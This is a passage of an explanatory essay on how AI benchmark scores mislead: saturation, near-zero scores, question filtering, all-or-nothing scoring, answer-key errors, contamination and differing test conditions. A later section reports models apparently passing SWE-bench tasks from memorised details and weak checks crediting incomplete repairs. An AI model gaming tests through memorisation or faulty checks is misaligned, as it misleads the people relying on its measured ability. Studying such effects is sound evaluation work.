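For the first row, the square root of 198 is 14.07, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09)/14.07), or 9.9 points. The actual gap of 3 points is 0.30 standard errors, so R is 0.30 and S is e^(−0.09) = 0.91, which is very high saturation. Using all 198 questions instead of their square root, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.14, and S is 0.28, which Akhtar and colleagues would call low.

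They shrank the number of questions because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the real numbers, the largest tests would have had tiny standard errors and would hardly ever have counted as saturated. Some shrinking is reasonable, since questions in a benchmark are often similar and scores on public leaderboards come from different test set-ups. But treating 198 questions as 14 is a very large correction, and the choice of the square root has no basis in sampling theory.

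Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. When they used the real number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore fairly good for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the figure of 29 out of 60 is much less reliable.

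The second row of the table shows a different weakness. The index gives this test 0.87 even though the best model scores only 3%, which is far from solved. The formula uses only the gap and the noise, not how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as an estimate of the ceiling, so the top model always appears close to the maximum. As a result, the index doesn't distinguish saturated tests from stagnated ones or from those that are still too hard for any model. They acknowledge this for LiveBench, which they describe as stagnated because S is 0.99 although the top models score only 79%. The 29 benchmarks are best understood as those on which the leading models were hard to tell apart, whatever the reason.

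The scores also came from public leaderboards, which often lack the newest models. Some of the 60 benchmarks have probably saturated since then, as ARC-AGI-1 has.

### What old tests are still good for

A saturated benchmark can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues write that if a benchmark is a sound test of a clearly defined skill, models that bunch together near the ceiling may simply have mastered that skill. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks there, also consider saturation less alarming than it seems.

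A nearly solved benchmark also gives testers an easy way to notice that something has gone wrong. In Vals AI's list, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 34.85% on GPQA Diamond, about half the 68.43% of Mistral Large 3, although it used six times as many tokens per question. The model may be that weak, but the grader accepts only answers worded in a fixed way, so a tester would want to check whether the model had failed the questions or the formatting.

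Older benchmarks are particularly useful for measuring reliability, meaning whether a model can do a simple task every time. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. Developers tend to abandon a benchmark at about 95% and attribute the remaining failures to errors in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked whether that was justified in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave several frontier models questions from 15 older benchmarks, inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

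On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures, but real mistakes remained. On most of the cleaned tests, no model got everything right. When a question described someone who stirred their coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it" got full of ink, most models answered that "it" was the pen. Asked to identify the second of two events, several models gave the first over 85% of the time. Harder tests alone would not have revealed these mistakes, though models newer than those of January 2025 may well avoid them.

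Even a perfect score is limited evidence of reliability. The cleaned version of GSM8K has 274 questions, and a model that fails one such problem in a hundred would still have a 6% chance of answering all of them correctly (0.99^274). Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 questions without an error. Tests of reliability therefore need to be large as well as clean, and simple questions are much easier to write in such numbers than hard ones.

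Saturated tests can also show how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, both scored 91.67% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's runs. GPT-5.2 used about 23,600 tokens per question at $14 per million output tokens, and Luna used about 9,900 at $1.20. If nearly all of those were output tokens, the cost per question fell from 33 cents to just over 1 cent. The average time per question fell from almost three minutes to under one. The two models may still differ on harder work, so the price of capability in general may not have fallen at the same rate.

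Many of these benchmarks aren't saturated for weaker models. GPQA Diamond scores in the same list go down to 27%, and about half of the models score below 80%. According to ARC Prize, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 10.3% on ARC-AGI-2, while Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% and 1.9%. The older test is more informative for models at this level. Small models matter in practice because they are cheap and many people can run them on their own hardware.

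The same is true of models that are still in training. Hofmann and colleagues took six openly published models, much weaker than today's frontier, and tested 61 to 94 versions of each, saved during training, on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They first estimated the difficulty and slope of every question from the results of 102 other models. They then gave each version the question with the highest Fisher information at that version's estimated ability, updated the estimate, and repeated the process.

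To test whether a benchmark could still register improvement, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between measured performance and training progress. With 50 questions per benchmark, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for an earlier way of choosing questions. On MMLU, their method gave more stable and more predictive results than random selection while using fifty times fewer questions. Better selection can keep an old test useful for longer, but only while the test contains questions hard enough for the model, so it couldn't do much to distinguish ten models that all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

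Finally, old tests make it possible to compare new models with much older ones. Vals AI's GPQA Diamond results run from GPT-3.5, at 30.56%, to GPT-5.6 Sol, at 95.20%. Old tests with scores for many models also help anchor the scales that link different benchmarks. These uses are lost when developers stop reporting scores on old tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with MMLU and MATH-500. Indian models show their strongest results on those two tests, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, so anyone who wants to know how far behind they are would have to run the frontier models on both tests themselves.

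## How can a very hard benchmark mislead?

A test that is far too hard for current models hides progress much as a saturated one does. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 50 problems and its successor has a 1% chance. The successor is ten times as likely to solve any given problem, but there is still a 60% chance (0.99^50) that it solves none and scores 0%, as the first model probably would.

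When a model solves only a few problems, its score depends heavily on luck. Two correct answers out of 50 give a score of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13.5%. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which gives a similar interval, about 1% to 10%, for its success rate on problems of that kind.

A small rise from zero can be due to chance. If two models are equally good, each problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to be solved by either. The chance that the same model solves all k of those problems is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 6% for five problems and 3% for six. By the usual 5% standard, a model therefore has to solve at least six problems to count as better than one that solved none. Six problems are 12% of a 50-problem test but only 0.24% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), so large tests can detect much smaller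 improvements near zero.

The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how unstable rankings are when scores are near zero. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), dated April 20, puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. ARC Prize had made the scoring slightly more lenient in the meantime, but that can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell.

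### Questions chosen because models failed them

HLE's first scores were low partly because of its filter, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). They gave every proposed question to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question qualified only if all the models failed it. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

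A model may fail a question once and answer it correctly the next time, so its score on a benchmark built from questions it failed can rise by chance. Suppose a model never solves half of a pool of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of solving each of the others. A benchmark made only of the questions it fails on a first attempt would contain the 50 it never solves and about 35 of the others. On a second attempt, the same model should solve about 30% of those 35, or 10.5 of the 85 questions. Its score would rise from 0% to about 12% although the model hasn't changed.

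A new model that solves the easier half 40% of the time would score 20% on the full pool, up from 15%, and 16.5% on the filtered test. Someone who took the older model's score on the filtered test to be zero would see a gain of 16.5 points, but only about 4 of those points would come from the new model being better.

Using several models for the filter shrinks this rebound, since more models have to fail a question for it to stay in. With six equally able models whose luck is independent, only about 6 of the 50 solvable questions would remain, and a retest would give about 3%. HLE used four models to filter questions with images and six for text-only questions. When four of these models were retested on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%.

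Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers. They chose not to filter the questions more aggressively and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Guessing is another reason for caution, because about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, and random guesses on those alone could earn up to 4.8% on the whole exam. Three of the four retested models scored less than that.

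The filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a rival model can solve half of the pool, unrelated to the first model's half, with the same 30% success rate. It would still average 15% on the filtered test, while the model used as the filter would get 12%. On HLE's text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. Some of that gap may exist because o1 was used in the filtering and o3-mini wasn't.

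These distortions amount to a few points, or perhaps ten in a bad case, so they matter very little now that the best score is 74.2%, though they mattered a great deal when it was 8%.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many hard tasks have a long series of steps, and the model gets credit only if the final result is right. If every step has the same chance of success p, the steps are independent and the model can't repair a mistake, then its chance of completing a task with n steps is

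score = p^n

In the table, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next. The scores are percentages.

| Success per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10.7 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 90 | 34.9 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 95 | 59.9 | 7.7 |
| 97.5% | 97.5 | 77.6 | 28.2 |
| 98.75% | 98.75 | 88.2 | 53.3 |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the score from 35% to 60% on the ten-step tasks, and from 0.5% to 7.7% on the fifty-step ones. If each row were a year, scores on a test of fifty-step tasks would barely rise for two years and then rise rapidly. Over the same period, scores on the one-step test would appear to be nearing the maximum.

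Real models often notice and correct their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success on long tasks and probably makes the takeoff look too sharp. The general pattern still holds whenever a task needs many things to go right.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about this effect since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In a typical example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

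If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, taking the cube root of accuracy on whole sums gives success rates per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. The last step was also by far the largest increase in model size. Per doubling of size, accuracy on whole sums rose by about 6 points in the first step and 19 in the second, while success per digit rose by about 19 points and then 13. The larger model's ability therefore looks sudden in a plot of accuracy on whole sums, but not in a plot of success per digit.

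In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in general form and tested it. They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right, performance jumped for longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly.

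They also found that part of the apparent jump was a floor effect. More test questions showed that even the smallest models succeeded more often than chance. A test with N questions can't measure a success rate much below 1/N, and all-or-nothing scoring often produces rates that low.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also created the effect on purpose in image-recognition networks, which improved gradually but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly. They wrote that some reported sudden abilities appear to be mirages, but that real ones could still exist.

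Critics first objected to the replacement measure, edit distance. Berti and colleagues point out that if the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the edit distance is only one token although the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance tracked the share of correct answers poorly, and models sometimes had a better edit distance on harder questions than on easier ones. Smooth improvement in edit distance may therefore not mean that models are getting more answers right.

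Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pre-training loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, which gives partial credit.

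*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It reports experiments that trained small networks many times, changing only the random starting point. The results clustered into successes and failures, even under a continuous measure of error. According to Berti and colleagues, the chance of success rose smoothly with the size of the network. A single training run can therefore make a real jump while the average over many runs improves gradually. Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of openly available models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks.

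Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by today's standards, and it concerns differences in size within a model family, not successive releases. It still suggests that a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change in ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump also appears with other scoring rules, question subsets and prompts, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

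Partial credit isn't always the better choice. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that fails to start is of little use. All-or-nothing scores often measure what users care about, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of how fast the underlying skill improved.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3's squared efficiency score stretches the upper part of the scale. For each completed level of a game, *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, gives the full formula

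level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient first-time human player, such as the third-best of the five people who finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 1/3. A model can earn a little extra for beating the human on some levels, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

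The next table shows the scores of a model that completes every level but needs more actions than the human. The middle column gives what it would score without the square.

| Model's actions per human action | Score without squaring (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 44 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 33 | 11 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 |

*ARC-AGI-3* explains that without squaring, a model could take twice as many actions as a person and still get half the credit. The designers wanted to distinguish more clearly between models that play almost as well as people and models that find their way by trying things at random. So a model that scores 25% may have finished every game, or it may have played as efficiently as people but finished only a small part of each.

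To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as the median human on a level. A model that needs 100 actions against a human's 10 would therefore get zero instead of 1%. The designers consider the difference negligible, and it does have little effect on the score. But a model that would have finished the level slowly gets the same zero as one that would never have finished.

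The square also makes improvements look larger. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, almost four times the previous best. If both models had completed every level at a constant pace, the older one would have taken 3.6 actions for each human action and the newer one 1.8, making the newer model twice as efficient. In reality, some of the gain came from games that no earlier model had solved, and the total score doesn't separate that from the gain in efficiency.

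This rule counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without penalty. A better score may partly reflect more computation. ARC Prize therefore reports costs next to scores, and lists a cost of $26,000 for the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

### Questions that depend on the same skill

If 15 of a test's 50 problems require the same technique, and no model has mastered it, the score can jump by 30 points in a single release when a model learns it. If each of those 15 problems required a different technique, learning one would add only 2 points. The size of the jump depends on which problems the test's makers include, and they usually can't know in advance which ones will be similar for a model.

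Such clusters also make a score less certain than the number of questions suggests. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of questions as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number, m is the number of questions in each cluster, and ρ runs from 0, when results within a cluster are unrelated, to 1, when a model always solves or fails the whole cluster. Fifty questions in ten clusters of five are worth only ten independent questions if ρ is 1. The standard error of a 50% score then rises from 7 points to 16. With ρ at 0.5, the test is worth about 17 questions. The calculation that six solved problems are enough to beat a score of zero also breaks down if all six come from one cluster.

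ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this by checking how much their games had in common. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The levels within a game are still closely related, because later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. A model that gets stuck on the second level scores nothing on the rest.

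A model can score 0% on a very hard benchmark even when all it lacks is a good strategy, so the score alone doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

Clustering may partly explain Opus 5's jump on the benchmark. The jump was too large to be chance, because even in the worst case, where each of the 55 games used for official scores gave either 0 or 100, the standard error of a 30.2% average would be about 6 points. It is harder to tell how far the improvement extends beyond games of this type. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributes the improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

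On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's lead over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used. The results come from one private test, so they don't refute ARC Prize's explanation, but they are a good reason not to read the fourfold score as a fourfold gain in reasoning.

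Combining different kinds of questions in one score can also hide progress. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* divides questions by difficulty and finds that, as models grow, performance on hard questions can get worse before it gets better, while performance on easier ones rises and then dips. Berti and colleagues note that these trends together can make a total score look stagnant. Separate scores for each group of questions would show these changes, and would also show when a large jump came from a single group.

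### The case for hard tests

For comparing the best models, a test that is too hard still has an advantage over one that is too easy, because it becomes more informative as models improve, while the easy one becomes less so. ARC-AGI-3 was useless for ranking models in March 2026, but by November it separated some that were tied on ARC-AGI-1.

A very hard benchmark can stop being useful quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though only with a special test set-up. Under those conditions, the top score rose from near zero to the maximum in about nine months.

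Long periods of low scores can also be informative. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly for years, until reasoning models arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* presents detecting that change as the main achievement of the benchmark's first two versions. It's fair to discount that claim a little, because the designers are describing their own work. Still, if ordinary scaling had raised scores quickly, the test could not have shown so clearly that the new models were different.

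Hard tests also show what models can't yet do, provided that people can do it. Ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Models therefore can't have scored below 1% because the games were impossible, though "100% solvable by humans" doesn't mean that a typical person could finish all of them. The low score couldn't show how long the gap between models and people would last, and much of it was gone six months later.

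On some of the hardest tests, a single success matters more than the percentage. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on FrontierMath Erdős give only a rough idea of its success rate, but they show that the model can solve some open problems in mathematics. A perfect score on school competition problems could not show this.

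## How much do bad questions, training on the test and changed test conditions matter?

Some benchmark questions have a wrong official answer, a faulty automatic check or a statement missing something essential, so a model can solve them correctly and get no credit. FrontierMath had many of these, although expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before its launch in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Eleven months later, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the share with errors (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025).

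In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on June 12. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, the changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

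Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical, and reported similar rankings on the new version. The old results give a rough idea of how much the corrections could raise scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, or 38%, but only about 29 of those problems were free of errors. If it solved none of the faulty ones, it solved about 62% of the sound ones. Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version, so nearly half of the 50-point difference between the two models may come from the corrections.

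The true share is probably smaller, because models could still get credit on some of the faulty problems. In Tiers 1–3, at most 172 of the 290 private problems were free of errors, yet models had solved 165 of the 290 at least once by October 2025. Those 165 very likely included some faulty problems, since otherwise the models would have solved nearly every sound one.

The errors probably also made the models of 2025 look more limited than they were. In October of that year, Epoch AI estimated that these models would solve less than 70% of Tiers 1–3 even with unlimited attempts. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors and 20 to real difficulty, but errors probably accounted for some of those 20 too.

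### How errors shrink gains

Suppose that a share e of a test's questions are so faulty that a model can get credit on them only by luck. If the model would solve a share s of the questions on a flawless version of the test, then

measured score = (1 − e) × s + e × g

where g is the chance of matching a faulty answer key by luck. It is close to zero on FrontierMath, so the highest possible score there would be 1 − e. On a test with four options per question, g is about 25% and the ceiling is somewhat higher. If g is the same for two models, it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured gap is 1 − e times the real one. With 42% of questions faulty, a real gain of 20 points would show up as 11.6. Even a 2% error rate matters near the top of a test when analysts convert scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong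 ones.

MMLU's virology questions fit this formula well. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but in virology the share was 57%. With e at 57% and g at 25%, nobody should be able to score much above 57% in virology. The ten models compared in the paper scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, and between 86% and 93% on those without errors.

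Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changed the rankings. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to a tie for first. But only about 43 sound virology questions remained, and the Llama model led those in fifth place by only one question. The models were practically level before and after the correction.

### Do harder tests have more errors?

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of its tools and outside experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions from HLE. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

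HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, then ran their own check and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole exam. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so a good part of the gap between the two audits depends on how strict the auditors were.

Programming tests are also prone to errors, because their automatic checks can fail a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the test's 500 tasks, all of which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In one task, the checks load a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a model that repairs the program but gives the function another name fails.

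OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The table compares the audits.

| Benchmark | Questions the auditors covered | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 from all subjects | 6.5% (estimate for the whole test) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59%, or at least 16% of the whole test |
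| HLE, chemistry and biology | 321 without images | about 30% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 in the public part | about 30% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% |

The harder tests seem to have more errors, but the audits weren't equally thorough. Reviewers of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro had help from AI models that were much better at finding mistakes than any the MMLU reviewers had in 2024. An easy test can also have very bad sections, as MMLU does in virology, where many of the errors probably came from copying simple textbook questions incorrectly.

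There are still good reasons to expect more errors in hard tests. Few people can check the questions, and checking takes a long time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

Selecting questions that models fail makes this worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will remove 760 sound questions and leave 190. It will keep all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%, and human reviewers have to tell the faulty questions from the difficult ones. Ríos also traces HLE's errors to its rule for selecting questions.

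If this happened on HLE, many of its faulty questions should be fairly easy once repaired. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of that in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation given with the answer, which doesn't affect scoring. The rise in scores after the repairs suggests that about a quarter of the questions without images had a repaired statement or answer. All seven models in the paper's results table did better on these repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% on the whole corrected exam.

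The repairs may have exaggerated the effect, though. Experts made the final decisions about which answers were correct, but Zhai and colleagues used answers from AI models as supporting evidence, which could favor the answers that models tend to give.

### Training on the test

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, usually raises scores. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that in law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. This may be a sign of contamination, because a model that had memorized the test's wrong answers would match them more often than one that reasoned correctly.

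*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several versions of a small 7-billion-parameter model. One trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question from those benchmarks, about 13,700 in total, and averaged 53.3%, or 10.8 points higher. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%. Training on the test questions therefore raised the score by more than half as much as using about 80 times as much clean data.

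The effect varied widely between tests. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, so the model still failed most of the questions after training on them three times. On another competition, the score didn't change. Frontier models are far larger, and any one benchmark is a tiny part of their training data, so these numbers may not apply to them.

OpenAI tested whether frontier models had been trained on the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from public repairs to 12 open-source programs. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini could give the wording of a problem and the exact repair from just the task's identification number.

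GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. Its reasoning on one of them referred to a setting from a later version of the program. The hidden checks required that setting, but the task didn't mention it. Solving 31 tasks adds 6.2 points to a model's score on this test, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI didn't show that memory explains all 31, and some may be easier than its engineers thought, but memorized tasks could clearly account for a gain of that size.

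Later scores make SWE-bench Verified look even less reliable. At least 82 of its 500 tasks are faulty by OpenAI's count, which should limit an honest programmer to about 84%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed dozens of the tasks that OpenAI counted as faulty. The scores don't show whether it remembered the missing details or guessed them from conventions in the code, or whether OpenAI's engineers were too strict.

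Errors in SWE-bench Pro can also raise scores. Human reviewers found 34.1% of its tasks faulty. In 9.4% of all tasks, they judged that the main problem was weak checks, which can pass an incomplete repair. Even if a model passed every task with weak checks, the other faulty tasks should limit its score to about 75%, but the best score is 80.3%. OpenAI found much less contamination on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word.

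Researchers can also look for contamination by changing the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a test in which Lo and Lo altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered tasks, a drop of 13.3 points, and a second comparison showed a drop of 15.8 points. Training aimed at the original tasks could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder. Scores from a model that had never seen the originals would help separate the two explanations. *LeakScale* (2026) proposes a cleaner design, in which researchers train two copies of a model on opposite halves of a benchmark so that each half serves as a comparison for the other.

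FrontierMath allows a similar comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, can see only some of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions it doesn't have. On Tier 4, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI can see, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring. But Epoch AI held back only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage of 10 points. Both comparisons also used the old version of the benchmark, which had many faulty problems.

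Contamination generally inflates scores more on older tests, because their questions have had more time to spread across the internet. It can make a late rise on an older test look like progress, and make the drop in scores on a newer test look larger than it should. New tests can be contaminated too. SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, but its solutions had been public for years. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble those in a test, even when the test is private. This may be one reason private tests in Akhtar and colleagues' sample seemed to saturate as fast as public ones.

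### The same model under different conditions

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath at its high reasoning setting, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed more computation or tested on different problems. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290. If the larger set included the smaller one, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's score means about 58 solved problems and Epoch AI's about 32. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* raises similar possibilities after its author found the model weaker than expected on high-school competition problems.

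A model can also change while keeping the same name. BusinessGhana quotes ARC Prize as writing that the public version of o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested before release, and that every public version used less computation than the tested one.

Epoch AI's experiments with GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 separate the effect of a higher token limit from that of repeated attempts. The model scored 25% with the usual limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with ten times that limit, although it had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems under the usual limit. Epoch AI then ran the model 32 times with the higher limit and counted how many problems it solved at least once.

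| Attempts | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 4 | 39 |
| 8 | 43 |
| 16 | 45 |
| 32 | 46 |

The number of attempts made a much larger difference than the token limit. With a score of 46%, a user would get the right answer that often only if someone could pick it out from up to 32 attempts. This is easy when a computer can check the answer but difficult when only an expert can.

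Tools matter as well. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, scored 27% on FrontierMath in one attempt and 49% in sixteen. It solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection had solved in any attempt. Web search is a plausible reason, because some of the problems require adapting obscure results, but it was not the only difference between ChatGPT Agent and the other models.

Test conditions tend to become more generous over time. Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it, and reran only a selection of recent, strong models. A chart that combines old and new results will overstate progress if an older model could have used the extra tokens. Some of the increase is real progress, though, since many older models couldn't have done much with a million tokens. The only way to find out whether an older model would have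 scored higher is to rerun it under the new conditions.

Technical failures can lower a model's score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the old Tier 4, connection errors caused 3 of the 48 problems to fail repeatedly, and Epoch AI marked them as wrong. Those problems could have added up to 6 percentage points to the model's score of 19%.

### Rankings and rates

A distortion can change the order of two models only if it affects them differently. Answer-key errors often affect all models similarly, which explains why FrontierMath's rankings stayed similar after extensive corrections. Zhai and colleagues' repairs to HLE raised the scores of seven models by 7.8 to 11.5 points without changing their order. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first, so errors can still change rankings when models' scores are close or a test covers a narrow subject.

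Contamination and test conditions are more likely than bad questions to change rankings, because companies train on different data and run tests in different ways. A 13-point drop on altered tasks and a 21-point difference between two measurements of o3-mini are both larger than the gap between the leading models on most tests. Which of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 scores higher on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness.

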